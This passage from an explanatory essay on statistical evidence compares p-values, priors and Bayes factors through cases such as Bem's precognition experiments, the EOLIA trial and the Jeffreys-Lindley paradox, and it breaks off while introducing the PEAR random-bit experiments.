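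We usually know something more, though. As a commenter on Mayo's post pointed out, Isaac probably took the test because he thought he was ready for college, so he is not a random draw from the town. He belongs to many groups, including his town, his school and the students who choose to sit the test, and each has its own rate of readiness. Mayo argues that the answer changes with the choice of group, especially if someone makes that choice after seeing the result.

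Another commenter argued the opposite, asking whether a positive tuberculosis test supports the same conclusion equally well for two patients with the same symptoms if only one comes from a population where the disease is common. If the test is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, a positive result means an 83% chance of disease where one person in five has it, and a 2% chance where one in 1,000 does. Mayo answered that there are many ways to divide up populations, and that she would want to consider degrees of disease. This is true, but a doctor still has to decide whom to treat, and would decide badly by ignoring the difference in prevalence.

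Some scientific hypotheses resemble these patients more closely than others. A drug company that has tested hundreds of similar compounds can reasonably use their success rate as the prior for the next one. But nobody drew the hypothesis that the sun's gravity bends starlight from a pool of similar hypotheses with a known success rate. In a later post on Error Statistics, Mayo mocks priors that come from picking hypotheses out of "an urn of nulls". The urn is a fair description of the problem for a journal editor who wants to know how many of last year's findings were false. A physicist who wants to know whether starlight bends would first have to argue for a particular urn. In the table at the start, the chance of a false alarm at a power of 0.8 is 6% with one urn and 86% with another.

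## Why can one result justify different conclusions?

The American statistician L. J. Savage gave three examples. A tea taster picks out the milk-first cup in all ten pairs. A music expert looks at ten pages of score and correctly says whether Haydn or Mozart wrote each one. A drunk friend correctly calls ten tosses of a fair coin. All three results have the same p-value, 1/1024, but most people would believe the music expert, might well believe the taster, and would think the friend was lucky.

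If the alternative to guessing is that the person is always right, the Bayes factor in favour of ability is 1,024 each time. The priors in this table are only illustrations:

| Case | Prior probability of ability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea taster | 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 114 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Music expert | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 9,216 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Drunk friend | 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 977 | 0.001 |

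The taster's probability rises the most, because the expert's was already high and the friend's was too low for a factor of 1,024 to make his claim believable. In *Introduction to Statistics for Astronomers and Physicists*, Wright (2022) gives students three similar cases and describes how his own opinions changed. After ten correct answers each, he still didn't believe the friend who called coin tosses, and he was surer than before about a pianist who could tell Mozart from Beethoven. He changed his mind only about a self-taught wine critic, whom he had doubted.

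In the opening lecture of *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), Savage said that data "tell us only how to modify our opinions", not which opinion is justified. He thought that science is objective to the extent that different opinions converge as evidence builds up, and he warned that they converge unevenly. With a prior of one in a million, the probability that the friend is clairvoyant is 0.1% after ten correct calls, 51% after twenty and 99.9% after thirty. Someone with a prior of 10^-20 would need 67 correct calls to get past 50%.

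Frequentists can also treat the three people differently. An investigator could demand a p-value below 0.05 from the music expert but below one in a million from the friend, who would need at least twenty correct calls in a row. In practice this comes close to the Bayesian verdict, but the investigator's doubts about clairvoyance affect the choice of threshold and don't appear as a number in the analysis.

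### Cromwell's rule

If someone gives clairvoyance a prior probability of 0, the prior odds are also 0, and multiplying them by any Bayes factor still gives 0. No number of correct calls could change that person's mind. Evidence can't change a prior of 1 either. The British statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve 0 and 1 for statements that are false or true by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, such as one in a million, because otherwise you would have to ignore samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts.

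A prior probability of zero can cause trouble in less fanciful cases. Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and tosses one of them three times, getting three heads. An observer who thinks the stranger picked a coin at random should now be 80% sure it is the two-headed one. An observer who took for granted that the coin was fair will still give the two-headed coin a probability of zero after a thousand heads. A real person would drop the assumption long before that, but Bayes' theorem can't determine when to do so, because it only moves probability between hypotheses that had some to begin with.

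### Tricks and mistakes

A hypothesis can also get a prior of zero because nobody thought to include it. The calculation for the drunk friend allowed only for luck and clairvoyance, but he might have swapped the coin, or the scorekeeper might have made mistakes.

Suppose the prior probability that some trick or error guarantees him a perfect score is one in 1,000, and the prior for clairvoyance is still one in a million. The posterior for each hypothesis is its prior times the probability of the result under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products. For ten correct calls, the products are about 0.000976 for luck, 0.001 for a trick or error, and 0.000001 for clairvoyance.

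| Correct calls in a row | Luck | Trick or error | Clairvoyance | Clairvoyance if tricks and errors are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Thirty correct calls rule out luck, but the explanation is then almost certainly a trick rather than clairvoyance. Either would produce a perfect score, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a trick however long the run continues.

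The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to a published telepathy experiment in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Gloria Stewart guessed at 37,100 cards, with a one in five chance of getting each right by luck. The expected number of correct guesses was 7,420, with a standard deviation of about 77, but the experimenters reported 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations more. The Bayes factor in favour of a hit rate of 25.4% over one of 20% is about 10^136. Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at roughly 10^-10, so if luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, he should have been practically certain that Stewart was telepathic.

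Jaynes did not believe that Stewart was telepathic, because he could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations. The record-keepers might have made mistakes, Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the results. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, and thought each one more probable than telepathy. On his account, a more impressive score only makes a reader who shares this view more confident of deception. He adds that later investigations further supported deception in this case.

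A sceptic who reasons like this can still learn from a better experiment. In the coin example, suppose the doubters bring their own coin and toss it themselves, and that these precautions would prevent all but one in 10,000 tricks or errors. Thirty correct calls would then raise the probability of clairvoyance to 91%.

Reasonable sceptics can also be wrong. Jaynes points out that when the French mathematician Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Other researchers also doubted Jaynes and a colleague when they announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. The doubts lasted until the two gave away the programs so that others could try the method on their own data.

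### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, with more than 1,000 participants in all. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or the right of a screen. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of about 0.01. Other experiments reversed the usual order of familiar effects. In two of them, Bem reported that people remembered words better if they rehearsed them after the test. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results.

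Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objected first that Bem's precognition experiments were partly exploratory. The first experiment used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures as well as erotic ones, and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If another type had shown one, Bem could have built a different story around it. They also objected that precognition is very improbable to begin with, since nobody has proposed a mechanism and casinos make money. They calculated that a gambler who could foresee roulette colours 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 49% chance of reaching a million before going broke.

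Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition a prior probability of 10^-20. A flawless experiment with a Bayes factor of 19 in its favour would raise this only to about 2 × 10^-19. The prior follows Cromwell's rule because it is not zero, so enough evidence could overcome it. They calculated that about 2,000 participants with results like those in the first experiment would be enough, giving a Bayes factor of around 10^24. But that factor compares precognition only with luck. By Jaynes's argument, the experiment would also have to make a hidden mistake less probable than 10^-20, which no experimenter could promise. Wagenmakers and colleagues did specify that the experiment be done with the utmost care, and they recommended running it together with sceptics.

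They also calculated Bayes factors, which do not depend on the prior probability of precognition, for ten of Bem's tests. One test gave what they called substantial evidence for precognition, meaning a Bayes factor between 3 and 10. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six barely favoured either side.

Later that year, Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that these Bayes factors depended on a second kind of prior. The hypothesis that precognition exists doesn't specify how strong it is, so the analyst must also decide how probable each effect size would be if precognition existed. These assumptions about effect size can change the Bayes factor a great deal, whereas the prior probability of precognition doesn't affect it.

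Two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same score if they expect different hit rates from a taster with ability. Suppose a taster gets sixty of 100 pairs right in a tea test. If the first analyst assumes that a taster with ability has a hit rate of exactly 0.6, the Bayes factor is about 7.5 in favour of ability. The second analyst thinks such a taster has a 10% chance of having a hit rate of 0.6 and a 90% chance of having one of 0.9. A taster with a hit rate of 0.9 would almost never score as low as sixty, so the second analyst's Bayes factor is about 0.75, which slightly favours guessing.

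Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a default prior distribution, which gives a 57% probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations and a 6% probability to effects above 10. Bem and colleagues called this "wildly unrealistic", because the average effect in Bem's experiments was 0.22 and effects in psychology are usually small. They used a narrower distribution, with a 90% probability that the effect is no larger than 0.5. With this prior, the Bayes factor in favour of precognition rose from 1.64 to 4.94 for the first experiment, and from 0.632 to 13,669 for all nine experiments together.

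The table combines these two Bayes factors with three prior probabilities. It gives the posterior probability of precognition, assuming luck is the only alternative.

| Prior probability of precognition | Wide range of effect sizes (Bayes factor 0.632) | Narrow range (Bayes factor 13,669) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.00006% | 1.3% |
| 10^-20 | 6 × 10^-21 | 1.4 × 10^-16 |

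Bem and colleagues make the stronger argument about effect sizes. Wagenmakers and colleagues said they chose the default prior because they did not feel qualified to be more specific, but their own casino argument implies that any real effect must be small. The narrow prior can also be criticised, because Bem and colleagues based it partly on earlier studies of telepathy and similar claims, which may have had the same flaws as Bem's. But a sceptic could accept it without trusting those studies. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* likewise criticises psychologists for failing to turn what they know into prior distributions.

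The figure of 0.632 is also weak because it comes from multiplying the separate Bayes factors, as does the other combined figure. This method assumes that the effect size in one experiment gives no information about the effect size in the next. If all nine experiments shared one effect size, the combined Bayes factor would be well over a million by a rough calculation, even with the wide distribution.

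The case against precognition must therefore rest on the low prior and on the possibility that something other than luck or precognition produced the results, rather than on the default Bayes factor. Flexible analysis could have produced them without dishonesty, and someone who thinks it much more probable than precognition should suspect it first. Bem and colleagues answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set, but this weakens the objection only if Bem fixed the analysis of the replications beforehand. Bem had acknowledged in the original article that readers with a low prior might more logically suspect a hidden flaw, though he was explaining why he had avoided unfamiliar statistical methods.

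### The EOLIA trial

Medical trials rarely involve such extreme priors, but doctors can still draw different conclusions from the same result. The EOLIA trial tested early use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in 249 patients with very severe lung failure. After 60 days, 35% of the patients assigned to early ECMO had died, compared with 46% of those assigned to ordinary ventilation, who could also get ECMO as a last resort. The p-value was 0.09. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than keeping it as a last resort, and another concluded that routine ECMO probably had some benefit.

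In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the trial with several priors. Each prior was a distribution over the relative risk, which is the death rate with early ECMO divided by the death rate without it. To show how strong each prior was, they calculated the size of an imaginary earlier trial that would justify it.

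| Prior | Most plausible relative risk before the trial | Size of imaginary earlier trial | Probability that ECMO saves lives: before | After | Probability after the trial that it prevents at least 10 deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly enthusiastic | 0.67 | 100 patients | 95% | 99% | 65% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 | 264 patients | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Minimally informative | None favoured | Almost none | 50% | 96% | 53% |
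| Sceptical | 1.0 | 100 patients | 50% | 93% | 30% |
| Strongly sceptical | 1.0 | 264 patients | 50% | 88% | 13% |

The strongly sceptical prior has about as much weight as EOLIA. With almost no prior information, the estimated relative risk is 0.78. The strong sceptic starts at 1.0 and ends at 0.88, about halfway to 0.78. A prior based on earlier ECMO studies gave an estimate of 0.71 and a 99% probability of benefit. That probability stayed above 90% even when Goligher and colleagues reduced the weight of the earlier patients by 90% to allow for weaknesses in those studies.

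All of these readers should think early ECMO probably saves some lives, but they still disagree about how many. That matters because the treatment has serious risks and costs. The investigators designed EOLIA to detect a 20-percentage-point fall in mortality, and no prior in the reanalysis led to more than a 4% probability of a benefit that large. Goligher and colleagues left open whether an 88% or 96% chance of some benefit is enough to justify routine use.

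They also acknowledged choosing the priors after the trial's results were public. They argued that even the strongly sceptical prior was at the limit of reasonable doubt, because no modern trial of that size had found ECMO to be useless. But that prior is milder than its name suggests, since it starts with a 50% chance that ECMO saves lives. None of the priors makes harm more likely than benefit, and none gives any probability to an effect of exactly zero. With a prior that gives 50% probability to exactly zero effect and spreads the rest like the strongly sceptical prior, a rough calculation puts the posterior probability of benefit at about 51%, up from 25% before the trial. Leaving out an effect of exactly zero was reasonable, because it is hard to believe for such a drastic treatment, but the range from 88% to 99% depends on that choice.

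## How strong is the evidence behind a given p-value?

The dispute over Bem's experiments showed that the same p-value can correspond to different Bayes factors. But any given p-value limits how strongly the data can count against a point null, whatever effect size the analyst assumes. At p = 0.05, that limit is lower than most people expect.

### The largest possible Bayes factor

Suppose a result has a z-score of 1.96, so that p = 0.05. The alternative that fits the data best is that the true effect equals the observed one. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, the data are exp(z²/2) ≈ 6.8 times as probable under this alternative as under the null. Spreading the prior over several effect sizes can't raise this ratio, because the likelihood is then an average of the likelihoods at those sizes, which can't exceed the largest of them.

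An analyst could pick this alternative only after seeing the data, so 6.8 is a very generous figure. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, calculated the maximum under more reasonable priors. If the prior must treat positive and negative effects alike, half of it goes to effects in the wrong direction, and the maximum falls to 3.4. If large effects also can't be more probable than small ones, it falls to 2.4. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the maximum over all widths is exp((z² − 1)/2)/z, or 2.1.

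Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, gave a formula for the largest Bayes factor against the null that uses only the p-value. All p-values are equally likely when the null is true, but small ones are more likely when it is false. They described p-values under a false null with a family of curves, ξp^(ξ−1), where a smaller ξ (between 0 and 1) concentrates the p-values closer to zero. For any observed p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37, the curve that is highest at that value has ξ = −1/ln p, and its height there, 1/(−e p ln p), is the largest Bayes factor. The formula covers a wide class of priors but not all of them, and its results are close to those for symmetric priors that favour small effects.

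| Prior on the effect size if the null is false | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior, even all on the observed effect | 6.8 | 28 | 51 | 224 |
| Any prior symmetric about zero | 3.4 | 14 | 26 | 112 |
| Symmetric, with large effects no more probable than small ones | 2.4 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 55 |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 41 |
| Formula 1/(−e p ln p) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 53 |

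Each maximum for the Bayes factor sets a minimum for the posterior probability of the null:

| Prior odds of a real effect | P-value | Null at least this probable, under any prior on effect size | Null at least this probable, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.05 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.005 | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.05 | 59% | 80% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.005 | 16% | 42% |

If the prior odds of a real effect are 1 to 10, the null is still more likely than not after a p-value of 0.05, even with the most favourable prior on effect size. With a p-value of 0.005, which some researchers want as the new threshold, the null could still have a 42% probability. Colquhoun's figure of 26% for even prior odds and p = 0.05 is slightly below the formula's 29% because he assumed a single effect size, which the formula doesn't cover.

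These are minimums, so the actual probability of the null may be much higher. Berger and Sellke point out that we shouldn't reject the null when the minimum is high, but that a low minimum isn't enough to justify rejecting it.

### Do p-values overstate the evidence?

Berger and Sellke concluded that p-values "can be highly misleading measures of the evidence" against a point null. They calculated that, to end up with a 5% probability for the null after seeing p = 0.05, a Bayesian would have to be biased enough to give it a prior probability of only 15% and spread the rest over effect sizes in the symmetric way that best suits the data. They argued that nobody would accept such an analysis, but that an experimenter can reach the same conclusion by reporting that p = 0.05.

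They also put the argument in terms of frequencies, for readers who distrust priors. In their example, an astronomer reviews past tests whose null hypotheses have since been settled, about half of them true and half false. Among the tests with z-scores between 1.96 and 2, at least 22% of the null hypotheses will have been true in the long run, however large the real effects were.

Berger and Sellke mainly blamed the practice of counting results more extreme than the one observed. Suppose a Bayesian with even prior odds knows only that p was 0.05 or less, and expects any real effect to be enormous. A result in that range is then practically certain if the effect is real and has a 5% chance if it isn't, so the posterior probability of the null is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, which is almost the same as the p-value. As in Colquhoun's calculations, the null becomes more probable once we learn that p was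 exactly 0.05. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had already made the same objection, that a p-value counts against a hypothesis for not having "predicted something that has not happened".

In a comment on Mayo's blog post *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014), the statistician Stephen Senn called it a "naive error of units" to expect a p-value of 0.05 to match a posterior probability of 0.05. He compared it to criticising a minimum weight of 30 kg for a children's medicine because few children weigh 30 kg at 30 months. Senn is right that a mismatch between the two numbers proves nothing by itself. But the case against p = 0.05 doesn't depend on that mismatch, because data at most 2.5 times as probable under the alternative as under the null are weak evidence for anyone who measures evidence by Bayes factors. Mayo doesn't measure evidence this way,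 and she objects that critics simply assume this measure when they say that p-values overstate the evidence.

### One-sided tests

Casella and Berger (1987) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*. They pointed out that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not merely whether it is different. The null hypothesis is then that the effect is zero or negative, and the alternative is that it is positive. (This Berger is Roger, while Sellke's co-author is James.)

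In a one-sided test, a z-score of 1.645 has a p-value of 0.05. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally probable, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the observed effect, with a standard deviation of one standard error. Zero is 1.645 standard errors below the centre, so 5% of the curve lies below zero, and the posterior probability of the null is 5%. Casella and Berger proved that, for normal data and many other models, no prior that is symmetric about zero and has its only peak there can give the null a lower posterior probability.

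They then kept the one-sided question but put the null's entire 50% prior on an effect of exactly zero. The posterior probability of the null is now at least 21%, however the analyst spreads the other 50% over positive effects. Zero is the closest value to a positive result that the null allows, so this prior makes the null fit the data as well as it can. They concluded that the conflict comes from giving a single exact value a prior probability above zero, and that such a prior is not impartial.

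James Berger largely accepted the one-sided result, writing in 2003 that p-values and posterior probabilities disagree mainly when the hypothesis is precise and are often similar in one-sided tests. But in their 1987 rejoinder, he and Sellke said that Casella and Roger Berger's paper "pounds another nail into the coffin of P values". If a p-value of 0.05 can correspond to a 5% probability that the null hypothesis is true in one test and at least 29% in another, readers can't learn one way to interpret it.

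The match in one-sided tests also depends on the flat prior, which takes very large effects seriously. Carl Morris, a statistician who commented on both papers, gave the example of a candidate in a district where elections are always close. The candidate starts with an even chance of being ahead, and his true support is very probably between 40% and 60%. The three polls in this table have nearly the same one-sided p-value:

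| Voters polled | Supporters | One-sided p-value | Posterior probability that he is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 20% |
| 200 | 115 | 0.020 | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,046 | 0.021 | 2.4% |

In the smallest poll, 75% support would be surprising even if the candidate were ahead, because nobody in this district gets that much. The p-value is close to the posterior probability of the null hypothesis only in the largest poll, which would almost certainly detect a lead of the usual size. Morris concluded that p-values work well when a study has good power against realistic alternatives, and that otherwise they generally overstate the evidence. Casella and Berger agreed that p-values and posterior probabilities should differ when prior information is this precise.

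### The dispute over the lump

Whether to give a point null a lump of prior probability depends partly on whether it could be true. Stephen Vardeman, another commentator on the 1987 papers, doubted that any scientist asked to sketch their beliefs about the speed of light would draw a spike at one value. He said good scientists treat their theories as "convenient fictions". Casella and Berger added that researchers often run experiments to disprove a null and wouldn't run them if they expected to fail half the time.

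Berger and Sellke had already answered that a point null usually stands for a small range of values around it. Their bound for symmetric priors is the same for such a range, provided the observed result lies at least one standard error outside it. They defended the 50% prior as objective, and asked who would be impressed by a test that lowered the null's probability from 10% to 5%.

Mayo finds this defence curious because it makes the null harder to reject, then justifies this on the grounds that a rejection will be more impressive. In an imaginary dialogue, an official reports two studies of 100 fish each, both showing raised toxin levels with p-values of about 0.02. A critic dismisses them because he gave a 50% prior to the hypothesis that the toxin is of no concern. Mayo thinks such a conflict counts against the posterior probability, not the p-value. Her example works well because the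 official's question is one-sided. Nothing suggests that the average toxin level is exactly at the legal limit, so a lump of prior probability there would be hard to defend. The example is less effective against a lump on the hypothesis that precognition has no effect, which Berger and Sellke mention as a rare case where an exact null is realistic.

In a 2013 commentary for the journal *Epidemiology*, the Bayesian statistician Andrew Gelman also rejected the lump of prior probability at zero for his own fields. He argued that it makes little sense in epidemiology and political science, where true effects are typically neither zero nor enormous. But he does not trust the flat prior either. A sociologist had claimed that attractive parents have more daughters, and after correction for multiple comparisons the two-sided p-value was about 0.2. With a flat prior, this gives a 90% probability that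 the true difference is in the claimed direction. Gelman thought this absurd, since known influences on the sex ratio change it by less than half a percentage point. A prior centred on zero that reflected this knowledge lowered the probability to about 60%.

Physicists give more weight to exact nulls. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, wrote that statisticians who doubt that anyone believes a point null "have evidently not been socializing with many HEP physicists" (high energy physics). One such null is that the photon has a mass of exactly zero. Physicists expect to extend the Standard Model, their current theory of particles and forces, but they expect it to remain the correct mathematical limit of whatever replaces it. Cousins accepts that descriptions of particle detectors are only approximate, but says that careful calibration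 still lets experimenters test the underlying law. He also quotes the physicist Philip Anderson, who proposed a prior probability of about 1/2 that there is no fifth force of nature. Assuming that the force exists and measuring only its strength would give its absence almost no prior probability.

Gelman and Cousins can both be right because they describe different fields. A lump of prior probability on a single value is appropriate when a credible theory picks out that value, or when the value stands for a range too narrow for the experiment to distinguish from a point. Researchers who test zero only by convention have neither reason to use one. Even without a lump, at p = 0.05 the data can't support any single effect size more than 6.8 times as strongly as zero, because that ratio compares only the likelihoods of the two values and doesn't depend on the prior.

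### Jeffreys's approximation

The bounds give the strongest evidence against the null that a p-value can provide, but someone who chooses a particular prior can calculate the Bayes factor itself. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, revived a shortcut for this that Jeffreys introduced in the 1930s. Under the null, the probability density of the estimate is a bell curve centred on zero, and its height at the observed value is exp(−z²/2) divided by √(2π) times the standard error. Under the alternative, the density is an average over all the effect sizes that the prior allows. If the prior is nearly flat across the few standard errors around the estimate, this average is close to the prior's height at the estimate. Dividing the height under the null by the prior's height therefore gives approximately the Bayes factor in favour of the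 null.

The usual choice is a "unit-information" prior, which contains as much information as one observation. If this prior is centred on the estimate, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is √n × exp(−z²/2), where n is the effective sample size. For p-values up to 0.10, exp(−z²/2) is roughly 3p, so the Bayes factor is roughly 3p√n. With n = 100 and p = 0.05, this is 1.5, so the data slightly favour the null even though a significance test would reject it. With the same n and p = 0.005, 3p√n is 0.15, or 6.7 in favour of the alternative, but √n × exp(−z²/2) gives about 5.1 in favour of the alternative, because 3p is too low for small p-values.

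For a single group, n is the number of observations. For two groups, n is the product of their sizes divided by their sum, so two groups of 50 have an effective sample size of 25. Because the formula uses the square root of n, the same p-value is weaker evidence against the null in a larger sample.

Aust and colleagues list five conditions for the approximation:

- The tested parameter must be separable from the model's other parameters, or the priors on those must be vague.
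- The estimate must be approximately normal.
- The prior must be smooth, must add up to 1 and must not rule out the observed effect.
- The prior must be wide or the standard error small, so that the prior changes little near the estimate.
- The p-value must not include a correction for multiple comparisons.

They compared the approximation with a standard default Bayes factor on 704 published t-tests, which test differences between means. It was off by more than a factor of three only in very small samples. They also found close agreement for 39 published comparisons of two proportions. Jeffreys thought that an error of a factor of three would seldom matter, but near p = 0.05 it could turn a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of the null into one of 2 in favour of the alternative.

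This check shows that the shortcut reproduces the default Bayes factor, but not that the default prior is sensible. For the t-tests, the default was the same wide prior that Bem and colleagues had rejected as unrealistic. Suppose 100 observations give p = 0.05. With a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation equals that of the data, the exact Bayes factor is 1.5 in favour of the null. With a prior a quarter as wide, chosen because the researcher expects small effects, it is 1.9 in favour of the alternative. Neither exceeds the limit of 2.1 for bell curves, so p = 0.05 is at best weak evidence against the null, but the prior determines which hypothesis it favours. Aust and colleagues recommend the wide prior for researchers with little background knowledge and accept narrower ones when more is known.

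### Surprise in bits

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland prefers to keep the p-value and change how people read it. As Aust and colleagues describe his proposal, a p-value measures how far the data conflict with the null, and researchers can convert it to bits of surprise using s = −log₂(p). One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads once, and each further head in a row adds another. The taster's perfect score on ten pairs of cups has a p-value of 1/1024, or exactly 10 bits of surprise. A p-value of 0.05 has 4.3 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row, and a p-value of 0.005 has 7.6 bits.

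Surprise is calculated without an alternative hypothesis, so it doesn't measure how much the data support one. Aust and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads five times in five tosses. The p-value for a fair coin is 1/32, which is 5 bits of surprise. The Bayes factor is 32 in favour of a two-headed coin, but only 1.17 in favour of a tosser who gets heads about 51.5% of the time. If the fifth toss had been tails, the surprise would have fallen to 2.4 bits, and the two-headed coin would have been impossible.

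Converting a p-value to bits adds no information, so it doesn't settle whether p = 0.05 is good evidence. But readers are unlikely to mistake 4.3 bits for the probability that the null is true. At p = 0.05, the data carry 4.3 bits of surprise under the null, while the formula's maximum Bayes factor of 2.5 is equivalent to only 1.3 bits of support for a rival hypothesis on the same scale.

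## How can a large study reject a hypothesis that Bayesian analysis supports?

Under Jeffreys's approximation, a given p-value is weaker evidence against a point null when the sample is larger. In a large enough sample, a significance test can therefore reject the null while the Bayes factor strongly favours it. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

### The same z-score in larger samples

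Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and we want to test the null hypothesis that its mean is exactly zero. The sample mean has a standard error of 1/√n, so its z-score is √n times the sample mean. For the case where the null is false, the analyst gives the true mean a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ.

Each hypothesis then predicts a bell curve for the sample mean. Under the null, the curve has a variance of 1/n. Under the alternative, the variance is τ² + 1/n, because the true mean is uncertain too. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is the height of the first curve at the observed mean divided by the height of the second:

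Bayes factor in favour of the null = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

The square root is the ratio of the two heights at zero, and the exponential accounts for how far the observed mean is from zero. If n grows while z stays at 1.96, the exponential approaches about 0.15, but the square root keeps growing. The table uses τ = 1, and every row has a p-value of 0.05.

| Sample size | Sample mean | Bayes factor in favour of the null | Probability of the null, starting from 50% |
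|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 10.4 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 147 | 99.3% |

Robert (2013) calculated in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that the null hypothesis reaches a probability of 95% at 16,818 measurements. If the null starts out ten times as probable as the alternative, 164 measurements are enough.

Bayesian analysis can support the null in a large sample because the alternative spreads its probability over a wide range of means. With a million measurements, the sample mean has a 99.7% chance of falling within 0.003 of zero under the null, but only a 0.24% chance under the alternative, which puts most of its probability on means far from zero. A sample mean of 0.002 is somewhat surprising if the null is true, but far more surprising if the true mean could easily have been 0.5 or −1.

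Cousins notes that many people call the ratio of the standard error to the prior's width the "Ockham factor", because it penalises a hypothesis for being imprecise. Outweighing a strong result takes a large penalty. With a z-score of 5, the Bayes factor would favour the null only if the standard error were less than about 1/270,000 of the prior's width, which would take about 72 billion measurements in the example above.

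Cousins says the paradox also arises when the null is a range of values instead of a single one, if that range is much narrower than the standard error and the standard error is much narrower than the prior under the alternative. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, argue that the sceptic's prior only has to be more concentrated around zero than the rival's. But this limits how strongly the Bayes factor can favour the sceptic. If the priors have standard deviations of 0.01 for the sceptic and 1 for the rival, the Bayes factor in the sceptic's favour is about 98 in the last row of the table, and can't exceed 100 in any sample.

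### Jeffreys, Lindley and Bartlett

Jeffreys wanted something like this result before he had a test. In 1934 he complained to Fisher that seismologists kept a term in a formula if it exceeded some arbitrary multiple of its standard error, and said he wanted "a rule with some sort of argument behind it". The next year he published a Bayesian test for comparing two proportions, and noted that its critical multiple of the standard error rises with the sample size. He later explained that someone who finds a small departure from zero in a large sample has picked one value out of a long range, and should allow for that selection.

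Dennis Lindley called the conflict a paradox in 1957. He concluded that a result significant at the 5% level does not mean the same thing in a large sample as in a small one. He credited Jeffreys with noticing the difference first, but thought Jeffreys had emphasised how similar his tests were to Fisher's. Wagenmakers and Ly reject this account, and document the idea in Jeffreys's articles and books from 1935 onwards. But Lindley was partly right, since Cousins quotes Jeffreys as seeing "not much difference in the practical recommendations". Jeffreys thought that conflicts in large samples would be rare, and that researchers who met one should check whether their observations were really independent.

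The British statistician Maurice Bartlett soon corrected Lindley's calculation. Lindley had given the parameter a constant prior over an interval but left out the interval's length. Doubling the length halves the prior's height, which halves the average likelihood under the alternative and doubles the Bayes factor in favour of the null. Bartlett said this made the posterior probability of the null "much more arbitrary". Cousins notes that this dependence on the prior can surprise people who use Bayesian methods for estimation, where the prior usually matters less as data accumulate.

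The same happens with bell-curve priors. In the example with a million measurements and z = 1.96, changing τ from 1 to 2 raises the Bayes factor in favour of the null from 147 to 293. With τ = 0.01 it is only 1.5, and with τ = 0.002 the data favour the alternative by a factor of 2.1, the maximum for bell-curve priors at p = 0.05. A larger sample doesn't lower this maximum, but it means the same p-value can also occur with strong evidence for the null.

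### A hundred million random bits

The most famous example is the Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory's work on whether people could influence machines with their minds. *Engineering Anomalies Research* (Jahn, Dunne and Nelson, 1987) reported about seven years of experiments with a device that turned electronic noise into random bits. The 33 volunteers sat a few feet away and tried to raise or lower the count of bits, recording beforehand which they would attempt. The main analysis covered 522,450 trials of 200 bits each, or 104,490,000 bits.

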